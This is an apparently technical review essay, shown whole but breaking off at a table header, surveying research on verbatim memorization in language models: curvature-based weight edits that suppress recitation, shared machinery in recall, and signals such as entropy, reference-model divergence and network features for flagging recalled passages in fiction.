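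Finding the circuit behind an entry point would require pairs of similar sentences, one memorized and one not. These are much harder to build for fiction than for Wikipedia articles about athletes, thousands of which begin with a name, a date of birth, a nationality and a sport. The opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* has no such close match. The invented line about the driest of summers could serve as one, but patching between the two might only show how the model completes a contrast.

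The measurements also assume that two tokens compete, such as a full stop and "who". A novelist could follow "Ines closed the door and" with hundreds of verbs, so a score based on two of them would miss most of what the model might do. Contexts matched by embedding may still differ in tone, tense or point of view, and a circuit could respond to any of these.

Comparing two models removes the need to find a twin sentence, because both can read the same prompt. Researchers could train two copies of an open model further, as Huang and colleagues did, and include an unpublished short story in the data for only one. Any difference at the point of entry would come from training on the story. But a model may store a text repeated in a short burst of extra training differently from a novel whose sentences appeared in thousands of its training documents.

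## Can recall be separated from a model's other abilities?

If a model stored its memorized text in weights that did nothing else, deleting those weights would stop it from reciting without making its writing worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this result with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their edit stopped nearly all exact recitation without retraining, but it also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Huang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that such damage is hard to avoid, because a model recites text largely with the mechanisms it uses for ordinary writing.

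### Sharp for one text, flat for many

The edit relies on *loss curvature*. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Changing many weights slightly at the same time moves the model in some direction, and the loss barely changes along some directions but climbs steeply along others. After training, the loss is near a low point, so for a move of size t it rises by about

½ · c · t²

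where c is the curvature in that direction.

Earlier studies had linked memorization to high curvature, meaning that a small change to certain weights sharply increases the model's error on a passage it can reproduce exactly. Merullo and colleagues wanted to find the weights behind recitation in general, so they averaged the curvature over a large sample of text. In this average, memorization is linked to low curvature, because each memorized passage is sensitive to changing the weights in a different direction.

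For example, a model might have memorized 1,000 texts, each with a curvature of 50 along a private direction that doesn't affect the other 999. Every text also has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction that helps verbs agree with their subjects. The average curvature across the texts is 50/1,000 = 0.05 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. The private directions therefore look 20 times flatter on average, although each is 50 times sharper than the shared direction for its own text.

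The way the researchers estimated curvature may add to this. They used gradients, and Stoehr and colleagues had found smaller gradients for memorized passages, which a model already predicts well. Memorized text would then contribute little to the average.

Calculating all the curvatures directly is impractical. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million of them, and a table of how each pair jointly affects the loss would have a trillion entries. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, replaces this table with two much smaller ones:

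F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the model's predictions and is used to approximate the curvature of the loss. A describes how the inputs to the weight matrix vary together, and G does the same for the gradients at its output. A and G each have only a million entries in this example. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A, which gives a matrix the size of F. Merullo and colleagues calculated A and G from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training mixture, without needing labels for which passages the model had memorized.

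Both tables have main directions, called eigenvectors, and each direction has a strength. Pairing a direction of G with a direction of A gives one component of the weight matrix, and the product of their strengths is its curvature. Suppose G has directions with strengths 4 and 1, and A has directions with strengths 3 and 1:

| | Direction of A with strength 3 | Direction of A with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
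| Direction of G with strength 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Direction of G with strength 1 | 3 | 1 |

The four curvatures add up to 20. The edit keeps components in order of curvature, largest first, until they reach a chosen share of the total, then sets the rest to zero. With a share of 60 percent, it would keep only the first component here, since 12 is 60 percent of 20. The researchers used this share for two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. They chose the layers by trial and error, which required known memorized passages.

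Before removing anything, they checked whether memorized text uses the flat directions more than other text does. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1 percent more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorized passages did. Both kinds of text therefore use both kinds of direction, but to different degrees.

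### Recitation after the edit

In the main test, the model received 64 tokens from a passage in the training data and had to produce the next 48. In a second test, it had to supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations.

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off from examples of text to forget and text to keep. The other uses *singular value decomposition* (SVD) to split a matrix into components and drops those that the matrix amplifies least, without using any text. The last column of the table shows how closely each edited model's ranking of the ten most likely next tokens agrees with the original's, where 1 means perfect agreement.

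| OLMo-2 7B | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text | Agreement with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 1 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 0.91 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 0.91 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 0.97 |

BalancedSubnet worked on passages like those it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit stopped more than four-fifths of the quotations, even though it had no examples of either kind to train on. This is the study's best evidence that recitations of unrelated texts share something in the weights.

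The quotations may not have been more resistant to the edit than the training passages. The test for quotations required only eight correct tokens, while the test for training passages required 48, so even a modest disturbance could look like a near-total loss of the passages. In another test, the edited model still matched an average of 6.6 tokens of the passages it was asked to continue.

Curvature may matter less than the theory suggests, because the SVD edit did almost as well without using it. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the components a matrix amplifies most happen to line up with high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. In a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, however, the curvature edit was clearly better at removing quotations, leaving 27.7 percent intact compared with 39.6 percent for the SVD edit.

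As with the attention experiments of Menta and colleagues, it is unclear how much of the drop in recitation is specific to memory, because Merullo and colleagues don't report how often the edit changed the model's continuations of text it had not memorized. The increase in perplexity means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 17 percent, so many of those continuations must have changed too.

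The edit didn't erase everything, either. Huang and colleagues had devised a stress test that starts a prompt slightly earlier or later, or replaces one of its words with a similar one. In GPT-Neo 125M, these changes brought back a good deal of text that the model had supposedly forgotten. After two earlier kinds of edit, they raised the share of passages recoverable in full from 22 to 56 percent. The curvature edit did better, but shifting the prompt still doubled the average match, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect further training could bring some of them back.

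### Facts and arithmetic suffer most

The edited model kept almost all of its ability to reason about what was in the prompt, and lost much more of what it had to supply from its weights:

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
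| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The difference between the second and third rows shows up within a single quiz. On TriviaQA, the model's score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. How common a fact is also seems to matter. The edit hardly affected well-known relations such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. (The researchers ranked the relations using a related measure from an older OLMo model, so the ordering by frequency is approximate.)

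Arithmetic is a stranger case, because a model that can add should not need to have memorized each sum. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same explanation as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Average curvature doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it ranks directions by how widely text depends on them, and a flat direction could hold either a copied licence notice or a precise procedure for carrying digits.

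Stopping recitation does not always reduce arithmetic ability this much. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of training text to 6.0 percent, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 67.5 to 61.0 percent. The curvature edit lowered that score to 44.7 percent. It also stopped most of the quotations, so the larger loss may come from suppressing memorized text more broadly.

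The gains in logic are less impressive than they look. The score on expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent, but in the paper's own example of an improvement, the edited model works out half of the expression wrongly and still gets the right answer.

### Nobody tested the stories

Merullo and colleagues' evidence that the edited model still writes coherently comes from perplexity, the ranking comparison, benchmark scores and continuations about fifty characters long. They did not ask it for stories or have readers judge its prose. On the multiple-choice benchmarks closest to style, the score for recognizing sarcasm fell from 76.4 to 74.7 percent, and the score for putting adjectives in their natural order fell from 77.2 to 72.8 percent. These results are mildly reassuring, but a model that can pick the better of two sentences may still be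 unable to keep a character consistent for ten pages.

The short continuations are more interesting for creative writing. Both models received the opening of Emily Dickinson's "'Heaven' is what I cannot reach!" up to the word "cannot". The original model continued to the apple on the tree, as the poem does. The edited model wrote "go!" and then "The Earth—is what I know!". It kept Dickinson's dashes and subject and rhymed "know" with "go", but the line is new.

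Another continuation is harder to classify. In the parable of the wedding feast, the original model recited the King James Bible, in which the wedding was "furnished with guests". The edited model wrote that the wedding hall "was filled with guests". The New International Version also has this second phrase, so the model may have switched from one memorized translation to another. Merullo and colleagues would still count this as a successful suppression of the original wording.

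Given the first words of *Harry Potter*, the edited model put the Dursleys in "Privet Drive, London" and then continued with nearly the original sentence. An exact-match test would record a failure to recite from "London" onwards, though any reader would recognize the book. The researchers also counted near-copies, with up to a quarter of the tokens changed, and found them in 8.8 percent of the training passages and 23.8 percent of the quotations. That count would still miss a paraphrase with the same events, so a novelist using an edited model could get less copied wording but just as many borrowed scenes.

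Losing facts could affect fiction too. A story set in Lisbon draws on what a model knows about the city, so a model with a weaker memory for uncommon facts might write vaguer or wrong details. Perplexity would not show this, since it is a poor guide to what readers think of a story.

### Networks that had to memorize

It is hard to know exactly what a language model has memorized. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give some training pictures random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Merullo and colleagues did this with a tenth of the pictures. After their edit, the network reproduced 3.5 percent of the memorized wrong labels, down from 81.6 percent, and gave the correct label for 66.5 percent of those pictures, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

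Recall can be separable in one layer of a network but not in another. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated F exactly for each layer of a small image classifier instead of using K-FAC. They had added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to its training data. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the network still recognized real pictures almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated recall of the noise labels from recognition of real pictures.

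The sample used to calculate curvature also matters. In a version of the experiment with wrong labels, one of the later layers separated memorized from ordinary pictures well when Bernstein and colleagues calculated F from correctly labelled pictures, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones. The sample for OLMo-2 came from its training mixture, which contains the text the model memorized. Calculating curvature from text written after the training cutoff might therefore separate recall from other abilities better, though nobody has tried this on a model that writes prose.

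Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a rule from a series of number pairs. When the training data contained few rules, the models first became good at inferring new rules, then got worse as they memorized the ones in the data. Keeping only the sharpest directions of an MLP recovered about half of the lost ability, while doing the same to an attention layer made the model worse. This agrees with the idea that MLPs hold more of what a model memorizes, but the models had only three layers and were not trained on text.

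Even where curvature does track memorization, it may not identify individual copies. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, curvature shows whether a model as a whole has started to memorize but not how often it copies a given picture.

### How much of a recitation is ordinary writing

Huang and colleagues asked how much of a recitation a model could produce without any stored text. They used their two copies of Pythia 160M, only one of which had trained on the new sequences. Some early words trigger later ones, as their patching experiments had shown, but other tokens depend mainly on nearby grammar. For example, a closing bracket must eventually follow an opening one, whether or not the model has seen the passage.

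The second copy correctly predicted about 25 percent of 2,000 tokens that the first copy recited, so predicting those tokens required no memory of the sequence. The share would probably be higher for normal prose, because the test included sequences of randomly shuffled words. A larger model would also guess better.

For the other 75 percent, Huang and colleagues tested whether the second copy's weights could do part of the work. They fed the input of one MLP layer in the first copy into the same layer of the second, and counted how often the second copy then produced the memorized token. They compared this with two other cases, in which the second copy received the layer's finished output or neither its input nor its output. The reuse score is

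R = (p_input − p_neither) / (p_output − p_neither)

where each p is the share of cases in which the memorized token appeared. With invented shares of 40 percent for the input, 10 for neither and 60 for the output, R = 30/50 = 0.6. The second copy's layer would then achieve 60 percent of the effect, even though it had never trained on the sequence.

Most attention and MLP layers scored above 0.5, and Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization relies heavily on processing learned from ordinary text. In another experiment, they froze a model's attention patterns and it could still memorize sequences, which supports this conclusion. Models also nearly always memorized longer stretches of normal text than of shuffled text, which would be odd if they only stored strings of tokens.

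The reuse scores don't rule out a separate store, though. A few lower layers scored only about 0.3, and the researchers think these layers probably hold memorized information. If they do, the input to every later layer already contains some of the retrieved information, and a later layer can score well just by passing it on. The two copies also came from the same checkpoint and differed only in a short period of training, so most of their layers were bound to behave alike.

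### One process with two outcomes

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues that recall and creation are two results of the same process. Pham starts with *associative memory*, a type of network that restores a damaged pattern to a stored one. The damaged versions that lead back to a pattern make up its *basin of attraction*. When such a network stores too many patterns, it can also settle on new ones that match none of those stored and are often blends of several. Pham sees the beginnings of creativity in these new patterns, which physicists long regarded as errors.

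A network of units that are each +1 or −1 shows how a basin arises. Every unit takes the sign of a weighted sum of the others, and a pattern x is stable if, for each unit i,

x_i · Σ W_ij x_j ≥ κ

where W_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, and κ is a positive margin. Suppose three units support the correct value with a weight of 1 each and a fourth opposes it with a weight of 0.5. The sum is 2.5. If one supporter flips, the sum falls to 0.5 and the unit still comes out right. If two flip, it falls to −1.5 and the unit comes out wrong. A wider margin therefore tolerates more damage, and training each unit to be predictable from the others widens it. Language models also learn to predict tokens from other tokens, so Pham expects them to form basins too.

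Much of the thesis concerns images, but one chapter tests this idea on text diffusion models, which start with random tokens and repeatedly revise the whole sentence instead of writing from left to right. Pham trained models of 24 to 384 million parameters on different amounts of text, altered some tokens in a sentence and checked whether the model restored them. With little training data, the models restored training sentences perfectly but rewrote unseen ones, including their unaltered words. With more data, they restored fewer training sentences and more unseen ones, until they were equally likely to restore either. The largest model needed the most data to reach that point.

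Recall and composition may still be distinguishable when seen and unseen sentences have the same chance of recovery. That comparison is an average over ordinary sentences, and a passage with a thousand copies in the data could have a much larger basin. In Pham's image experiments, memorized pictures generally had larger basins than new ones and were more sensitive to small changes in the picture, although the sensitivities overlapped heavily on one of the four datasets. One process can thus leave measurable differences between copies and new work. Pham presents these results as correspondences between generative models and associative memory, does not claim to have found the causal mechanism, and did not test a model that writes from left to right.

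### Could a mechanical test tell them apart?

Even the basic arithmetic of a network allows two readings, according to Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Take the inputs 1 and 2 and these weights:

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first input (1) | 3 | 1 |
| From the second input (2) | 0 | 4 |

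If we read the weights by column, each output combines the inputs. Output 1 is 1×3 + 2×0 = 3, and output 2 is 1×1 + 2×4 = 9. If we read them by row, the inputs look like keys that retrieve stored pairs. The first input retrieves (3, 1) once, the second retrieves (0, 4) twice, and the sum is again (3, 9). Both readings describe the same calculation, so we can't tell from the formula whether a layer is recalling stored content or combining its inputs.

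Beckmann suggests a measurement that might separate the two operations. For each output, it is the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The result is 3/3 = 1 for output 1 and 4/5 = 0.8 for output 2. A ratio near 1 means that one input contributes nearly all the weight, as in retrieval, and a low ratio means that many inputs contribute. The inputs would have to be meaningful features rather than single neurons, which usually respond to several unrelated things. Beckmann did not test the ratio on a trained model, and leaves open whether any criterion of this kind separates the two operations.

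The proposal concerns facts and concepts, and it would be hard to extend to whole passages. In Beckmann's main example, a model first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature and then uses it to retrieve "basketball". Reciting Dickens presumably works in a similar way, with "best", "of" and the words before them combining into a cue that retrieves "times". But a model that invents a scene at a lighthouse also has to retrieve the fact that lighthouses have lamps. Recitation and composition would both involve combining and retrieving, so identifying each operation would not show whether the passage was recalled or newly composed.

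### Narrowly used weights and shared machinery

Merullo et al. and Huang et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The curvature edit separates weights by how wide a range of text depends on them, while the reuse scores concern the processing that turns stored information into words. A model could rely on narrowly used weights for the distinctive words of a passage and on its general command of English for the rest. Removing the narrowly used weights would then leave something like the new Dickinson line, which matches her style but not her wording.

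This also explains why the edit harmed the model's other abilities. If memorized passages, uncommon facts and arithmetic all depend on directions that few texts use, removing such directions will damage all three. Huang and colleagues predicted that removing memorized text without making the model worse would be very difficult, and the higher perplexity and lower mathematics scores support this prediction so far. It may still be possible, since a better choice of layers or a cleaner sample might reduce the damage.

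It remains uncertain where the text is stored. Pythia 160M showed the least reuse in its lower layers, but the edit to OLMo-2 7B changed layers about three-quarters of the way up. That edit may have disturbed a late step in recitation and left much of the text in place. This would fit both the trigger-and-store hypothesis of Lasy and colleagues and the finding that shifted prompts recovered longer matches.

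Neither side has the decisive test for prose. Because OLMo-2's training data is public, researchers could ask the original and edited models for the same several hundred stories, search both sets for long matches with that data, and have readers rate the stories without knowing which model wrote them. They could also compare how the edit affects the model's predictions of two novels by the same author, one that the model has memorized and one that it hasn't. If the edited model lost the wording of the memorized novel, predicted the other as well as before, and still wrote stories that readers liked equally, recall would be separable from the ability to write fiction. If its stories also began to lose character names and plot details, that would suggest that the weights used for recitation also help the model write ordinary fiction.

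## Can a recalled passage be flagged while the model is writing?

Infini-gram is fast enough for a program to search a model's training data after every token and flag the text when the latest run of matching words gets too long. But most companies keep their training data secret, and even with distinctive prose the program would have to wait about fifty tokens to rule out coincidence. A signal from the model's own probabilities or activations would not require the data and might appear sooner. None of the signals below has been properly tested on fiction yet. The most promising compares the model with a second model that was not trained on the same books.

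| Signal | What it requires | What else can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| High probability of each token | The model's probabilities | Clichés, refrains, names |
| Disagreement with a second model | Probabilities from both models | Facts or styles that only one model has learned |
| Features inside the network | Activations, and examples of recalled and other text | The subject or format of the examples |
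| Attention patterns | Attention weights for a whole passage | Kinds of text that models often memorize, such as licences |
| Use of low-curvature weights | The weights and a large sample of text | Uncommon facts, arithmetic |

The last two rows come from Dentan and colleagues' attention classifier and Merullo and colleagues' curvature components. Neither group tried to flag recall while the model was writing.

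### High probability and low entropy

A model that is reciting gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, so the simplest signal is a run of very probable tokens. A related measure, *entropy*, describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v)

With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 3.69 if forty tokens are equally likely, and about 0.1 if one token has a probability of 0.98 and another has 0.02. Entropy is available before the program picks a token, so the program could use it to flag a passage one step earlier.

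Both measures respond to any predictable text. After "There was no use crying over spilt", a good model should be about as certain of the next word as it is in the middle of a memorized chapter. Most clichés end after a few words, whereas a recitation continues, so averaging over a longer stretch would remove many false alarms, but it would also hide short quotations. Suppose 15 recalled tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, appear among 35 new ones, each with a probability of 0.3. The geometric mean over all 50 is 0.43, much closer to the new prose than to the quotation.

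A measurement of this kind is usually called a *probe*, and the choice of probe can reverse the result. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which an average over a fixed number of tokens disagreed with a measurement of the whole span or with a test of whether the model could recite the text.

Researchers have tried to correct for predictability. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026), a study of automated program repair, lists several measures that Yang and colleagues used for code models whose training data was unavailable. One relates a text's perplexity to its size after zlib compression. That helps with a refrain, because repeated text compresses well, but not with "her heart skipped a beat", which contains no repeated phrases. Another measure, the ratio between two models' perplexities, handles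 clichés better because the second model will have learned them too.

Comparison with a second model can greatly reduce the amount of text counted as memorized. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6 percent of a set of Python functions almost word for word, but a reference model completed 1.2 percent. After allowing for the reference model's performance, the study counted only 0.5 percent as memorized. For Rust functions, the reference model's rate reached 4.3 percent. Fiction is less predictable than code, so a reference model would presumably complete much less of a novel by guessing.

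### A second model trained on permitted text

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a second model to limit copying during writing. Their *safe* model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and their *risky* model trained on a wider mixture that may include copyrighted books. At every step, both models receive the text so far, and the program calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions:

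D = Σ p_r(v) · log [p_r(v) / p_s(v)]

where p_r(v) and p_s(v) are the probabilities that the risky and the safe model give to token v. D is 0 if the two models agree completely. It is large if the risky model puts most of its probability on a token that the safe model rates as unlikely.

The probabilities in the next table are invented, and for simplicity all other words count as one alternative.

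| Next word | Risky model | Safe model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in a stored line from a recent novel | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.74 |
| "milk" after "crying over spilt" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| A word in a line of Dickens that both models have stored | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| The surname of a minor historical figure | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.38 |
| "accordion" after "her father's" | 0.02 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

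The divergence can separate the recent novel from the line about spilt milk, which token probability alone can't do. But it misses the Dickens line. That is acceptable in a tool meant to prevent copyright infringement, because Dickens is in the public domain, but it's a problem for someone who wants to know whether the model recalled the line. The surname could cause a false alarm, since the risky model may have learned a fact without storing any passage about it.

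He and colleagues tested the signal with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model. The safe model was TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text. They used 180 prompts of each of three kinds:

- excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels that language models have probably memorized
- requests for biographies
- story prompts that people posted on Reddit in 2024 and 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended

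Llama wrote 50 tokens after each prompt, and the researchers recorded the divergence at every token, giving up to 9,000 values for each kind of prompt. The values were generally higher after the novel excerpts than after the other prompts, and the gap was widest among the highest values. The researchers pooled the values from all three sets and looked at the highest tenth. If the sets had been alike, each would have had about a tenth of its values in this group. The novel excerpts had by far the heaviest tail, while the Reddit prompts and the biographies produced few very large values. A second version of the test, which compared the models byte by byte, showed the same pattern.

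The Reddit prompts make this the most direct test so far on creative writing. Without them, the higher values could have reflected the difference between fiction and biography. A gap in factual knowledge probably doesn't explain the result for the novels either. TinyComma alone got only 9 percent of its biographical claims right, so Llama must often have supplied facts that TinyComma lacked, yet the biographies produced few extreme values.

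But a Reddit prompt is usually an idea for a story, while an excerpt from a novel is finished prose, so Llama may have written quite different things after them. Excerpts from novels published after the training cutoff would be a closer match. The comparison also groups the values by prompt, not by whether Llama recited anything. Llama may not have recited anything after a given excerpt, and it could have recited something after a Reddit prompt. The graphs therefore don't show how many recalled passages a given threshold would catch, or how many new ones it would flag by mistake.

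Both models in the test were base models. If the risky model were a chatbot, the divergence might be high throughout a story simply because post-training had changed the chatbot's style. Using a safe model with the same post-training would remove some of that difference.

### Where in the text the copying starts

In the continuations of the novel excerpts, copying was concentrated near the beginning. He and colleagues recorded where the first matching run of words started and found that the number of starts dropped sharply further into the text. The pattern was the same when they counted only substantial overlaps.

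Part of this drop follows from recording only the first match. Even if a copied run were equally likely to begin at any point, the first one would tend to come early. For example, if each position had a 10 percent chance of starting a copied run, about 41 percent of first matches would fall within the first five positions and about 24 percent within the next five. There is also good reason to expect early copying here, because the prompt ends in the middle of a real novel and the model only has to continue it. If a story about Ines slipped into someone else's novel on page three, the risk would presumably be highest just after the slip, not at the start of the story.

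The prompt itself can give a warning. For each of its tokens x_i, He and colleagues calculate

ℓ_i = log [p_r(x_i) / p_s(x_i)]

and average the five largest positive values. Excerpts from the novels tended to score higher than the other prompts. Averaging over the whole prompt worked less well in their method, so a few revealing tokens seem to matter more than the general level. These may be similar to the rare words that one attention head in GPT-Neo 125M responds to. A request for a new story about Hogwarts might also score highly because of the name, even if the model then wrote nothing from the books.

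The researchers use the average as a *prefix debt*. Their method, Anchored Decoding, gives the risky model a budget for diverging from the safe model. At each step, the budget is k for every token so far, including the current one, minus the debt and the divergence already used. With k = 1 and a debt of 5, the budget stays at zero for the first five tokens, so the safe model alone determines them. At the sixth, the risky model can diverge by up to 1. Unused budget carries over, so the two models can use little of it on ordinary phrases, where they agree, and diverge more on a later word. When the risky model would exceed the budget, the program mixes the two predictions in the proportion that uses exactly what is left.

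He and colleagues looked for settings that closed at least three-quarters of the copying gap between the two models. With those settings, a language model rated the fluency of novel continuations as high as 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for TinyComma alone, and up to 53 percent of biographical claims were correct. The method was only about 1.1 times slower than running Llama alone, so comparing two models at every token is practical. But the reduction in copying doesn't prove that the divergence is an accurate flag, since a program that switches to the safe model too often would also reduce copying.

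### Features inside the network

A flag based on activations would not need a second language model, but it would require knowing which activations to watch. *CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry is a *feature*, which ideally responds to one recognizable thing.

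They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 hardware designs written as code, and marked 300 of these as stand-ins for proprietary designs. They then compared 100 of the marked designs with 100 that the model had not trained on. If z_i is the value of feature i, its score is

Δ_i = |average z_i on the marked designs − average z_i on the unseen designs|

The researchers treated every feature above a chosen threshold as critical to memorization. Turning these features down made the output up to 80 percent less similar to the marked designs, while the share of working designs fell from 42 to 36 percent. Their program also calculates a risk score from the activations on each prompt and uses it to set how far the features are turned down. The score comes close to a flag, but they don't report how often it is right.

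The features may reflect the type of hardware more than memory. The marked designs included cryptographic circuits and specialized accelerators, and the paper doesn't say whether the unseen designs were of the same types. A feature that responds to cryptography could get a high score even if it was unrelated to recall. A similar comparison between *Harry Potter* and unseen novels might find features for wizards and boarding schools. The method also assumes that the model had memorized all the marked designs, not just trained on them.

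The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the number of critical features as 275 in one place and 1,552 in another. For transfer from one kind of circuit to others, it reports 78 to 85 percent effectiveness in the text, but also transfer rates of 12 to 15 percent, which appear in a table as 0.12 to 0.15 percent. So it is unclear whether the features would work for other hardware, and even less clear whether they would work for short stories.

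Work on image generators suggests a signal that doesn't depend on the subject. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simple network that removes noise from pictures. If the network has more internal units than training pictures, it can store a scaled copy of each picture in a separate unit. A noisy version of the third picture then strongly activates the third unit and hardly any other, giving a pattern such as (0, 0, 9, 0). A network trained on many pictures learns shared features, so a new picture might give (4, 5, 3, 4). Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern spiky and the second balanced.

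When the researchers trained the network on 5 photographs of faces, it stored them, but when they trained it on 10,000, it could produce new faces. They also found spiky patterns for memorized pictures in larger generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used these patterns to build a detector that they describe as highly accurate.

A language model might not show the same difference. An image generator reconstructs a whole picture at every step, while the activations at one position in a text mostly help predict the next token, so a spiky pattern could come from a stock phrase like "crying over spilt" or from an unusual surname in a new story. The mathematical argument also assumes that the pictures fall into groups whose averages point more than 90 degrees apart. Groups of prose passages seem unlikely to meet this condition because they share so much vocabulary and grammar.

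Image models and language models may also react differently to interference. Zhang and colleagues found that altering an image model's activations changed new pictures easily, but memorized ones were hard to change. In language models, random noise in the first layer disrupted memorized sequences more than unmemorized ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the interventions were different, but they are a reason to test the image detector on novels before using it on them.

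### Does planning show that a model is composing?

A flag could also look for signs of composition, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximated the model's MLPs with a more interpretable network of 30 million features, used that network to form hypotheses, and tested the hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

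After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word had therefore influenced the words before it as well as the rhyme, since "like a" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70 percent of cases the next line ended with the added word.

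Planning would be a patchy signal even for verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Claude had no plan in the other half or their method missed it. They also say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are success cases.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model was reading a new first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had originally ended its second line with "where true joy will sing", but with the difference added it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

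The change in rhyme doesn't by itself show planning, because adding the difference at the last word of a line might only change which sound the model tries to match later. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line again. It still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. The earlier words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely, as "bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to a reader who hasn't seen the first line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect in the four examples the researchers examined.

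The amount of planning a study finds may depend on its method. Maar and colleagues report at least some planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen3 models use little planning when they complete couplets.

Planning doesn't exclude recall, because a plan is only information about a later word, and a stored text can supply that information. After "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", a model that has stored the next line might have features for "are" active at the line break. Neither study of open models tested this, since both used first lines written by language models. (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did so specifically to avoid memorized couplets.)

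One word can also have more than one source inside the model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached "Austin" partly through features for Texas and partly through a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A rhyme could likewise fit a plan and also come from a memorized line.

An experiment could compare a nursery rhyme the model can recite with a new couplet of similar length and metre. The researcher would add the "green" features at the line break in each. If the new line changed to lead up to "green" while the recited line continued unchanged, resistance to a new plan might be a sign of recall. If both changed equally often, planning would not help tell them apart. Even a clear result would be hard to extend to prose, which has no rhymes and no obvious point at which a model would choose how a sentence ends.

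### A test for fiction

The design below combines methods from several of the studies above. It is a synthesis, not a published protocol.

The first requirement is fiction whose training history is known. Researchers could use two copies of an open model, as Huang and colleagues did, and train each copy on different new short stories. Each story would then be unseen text for the other copy. Varying how often each story is repeated in training would show how much exposure the signal needs. *Apertus* (2025) describes a similar experiment with open models, in which some passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, appeared between 1 and 128 times in training and others were kept out as a baseline. Neither of the two models memorized the passages, apparently because they were trained with a method intended to prevent it.

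The test should also include books that a model memorized in its original training. For Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* and the later books by authors it had trained on would be a good start. The passages would fall into four groups:

| Passages | What they test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
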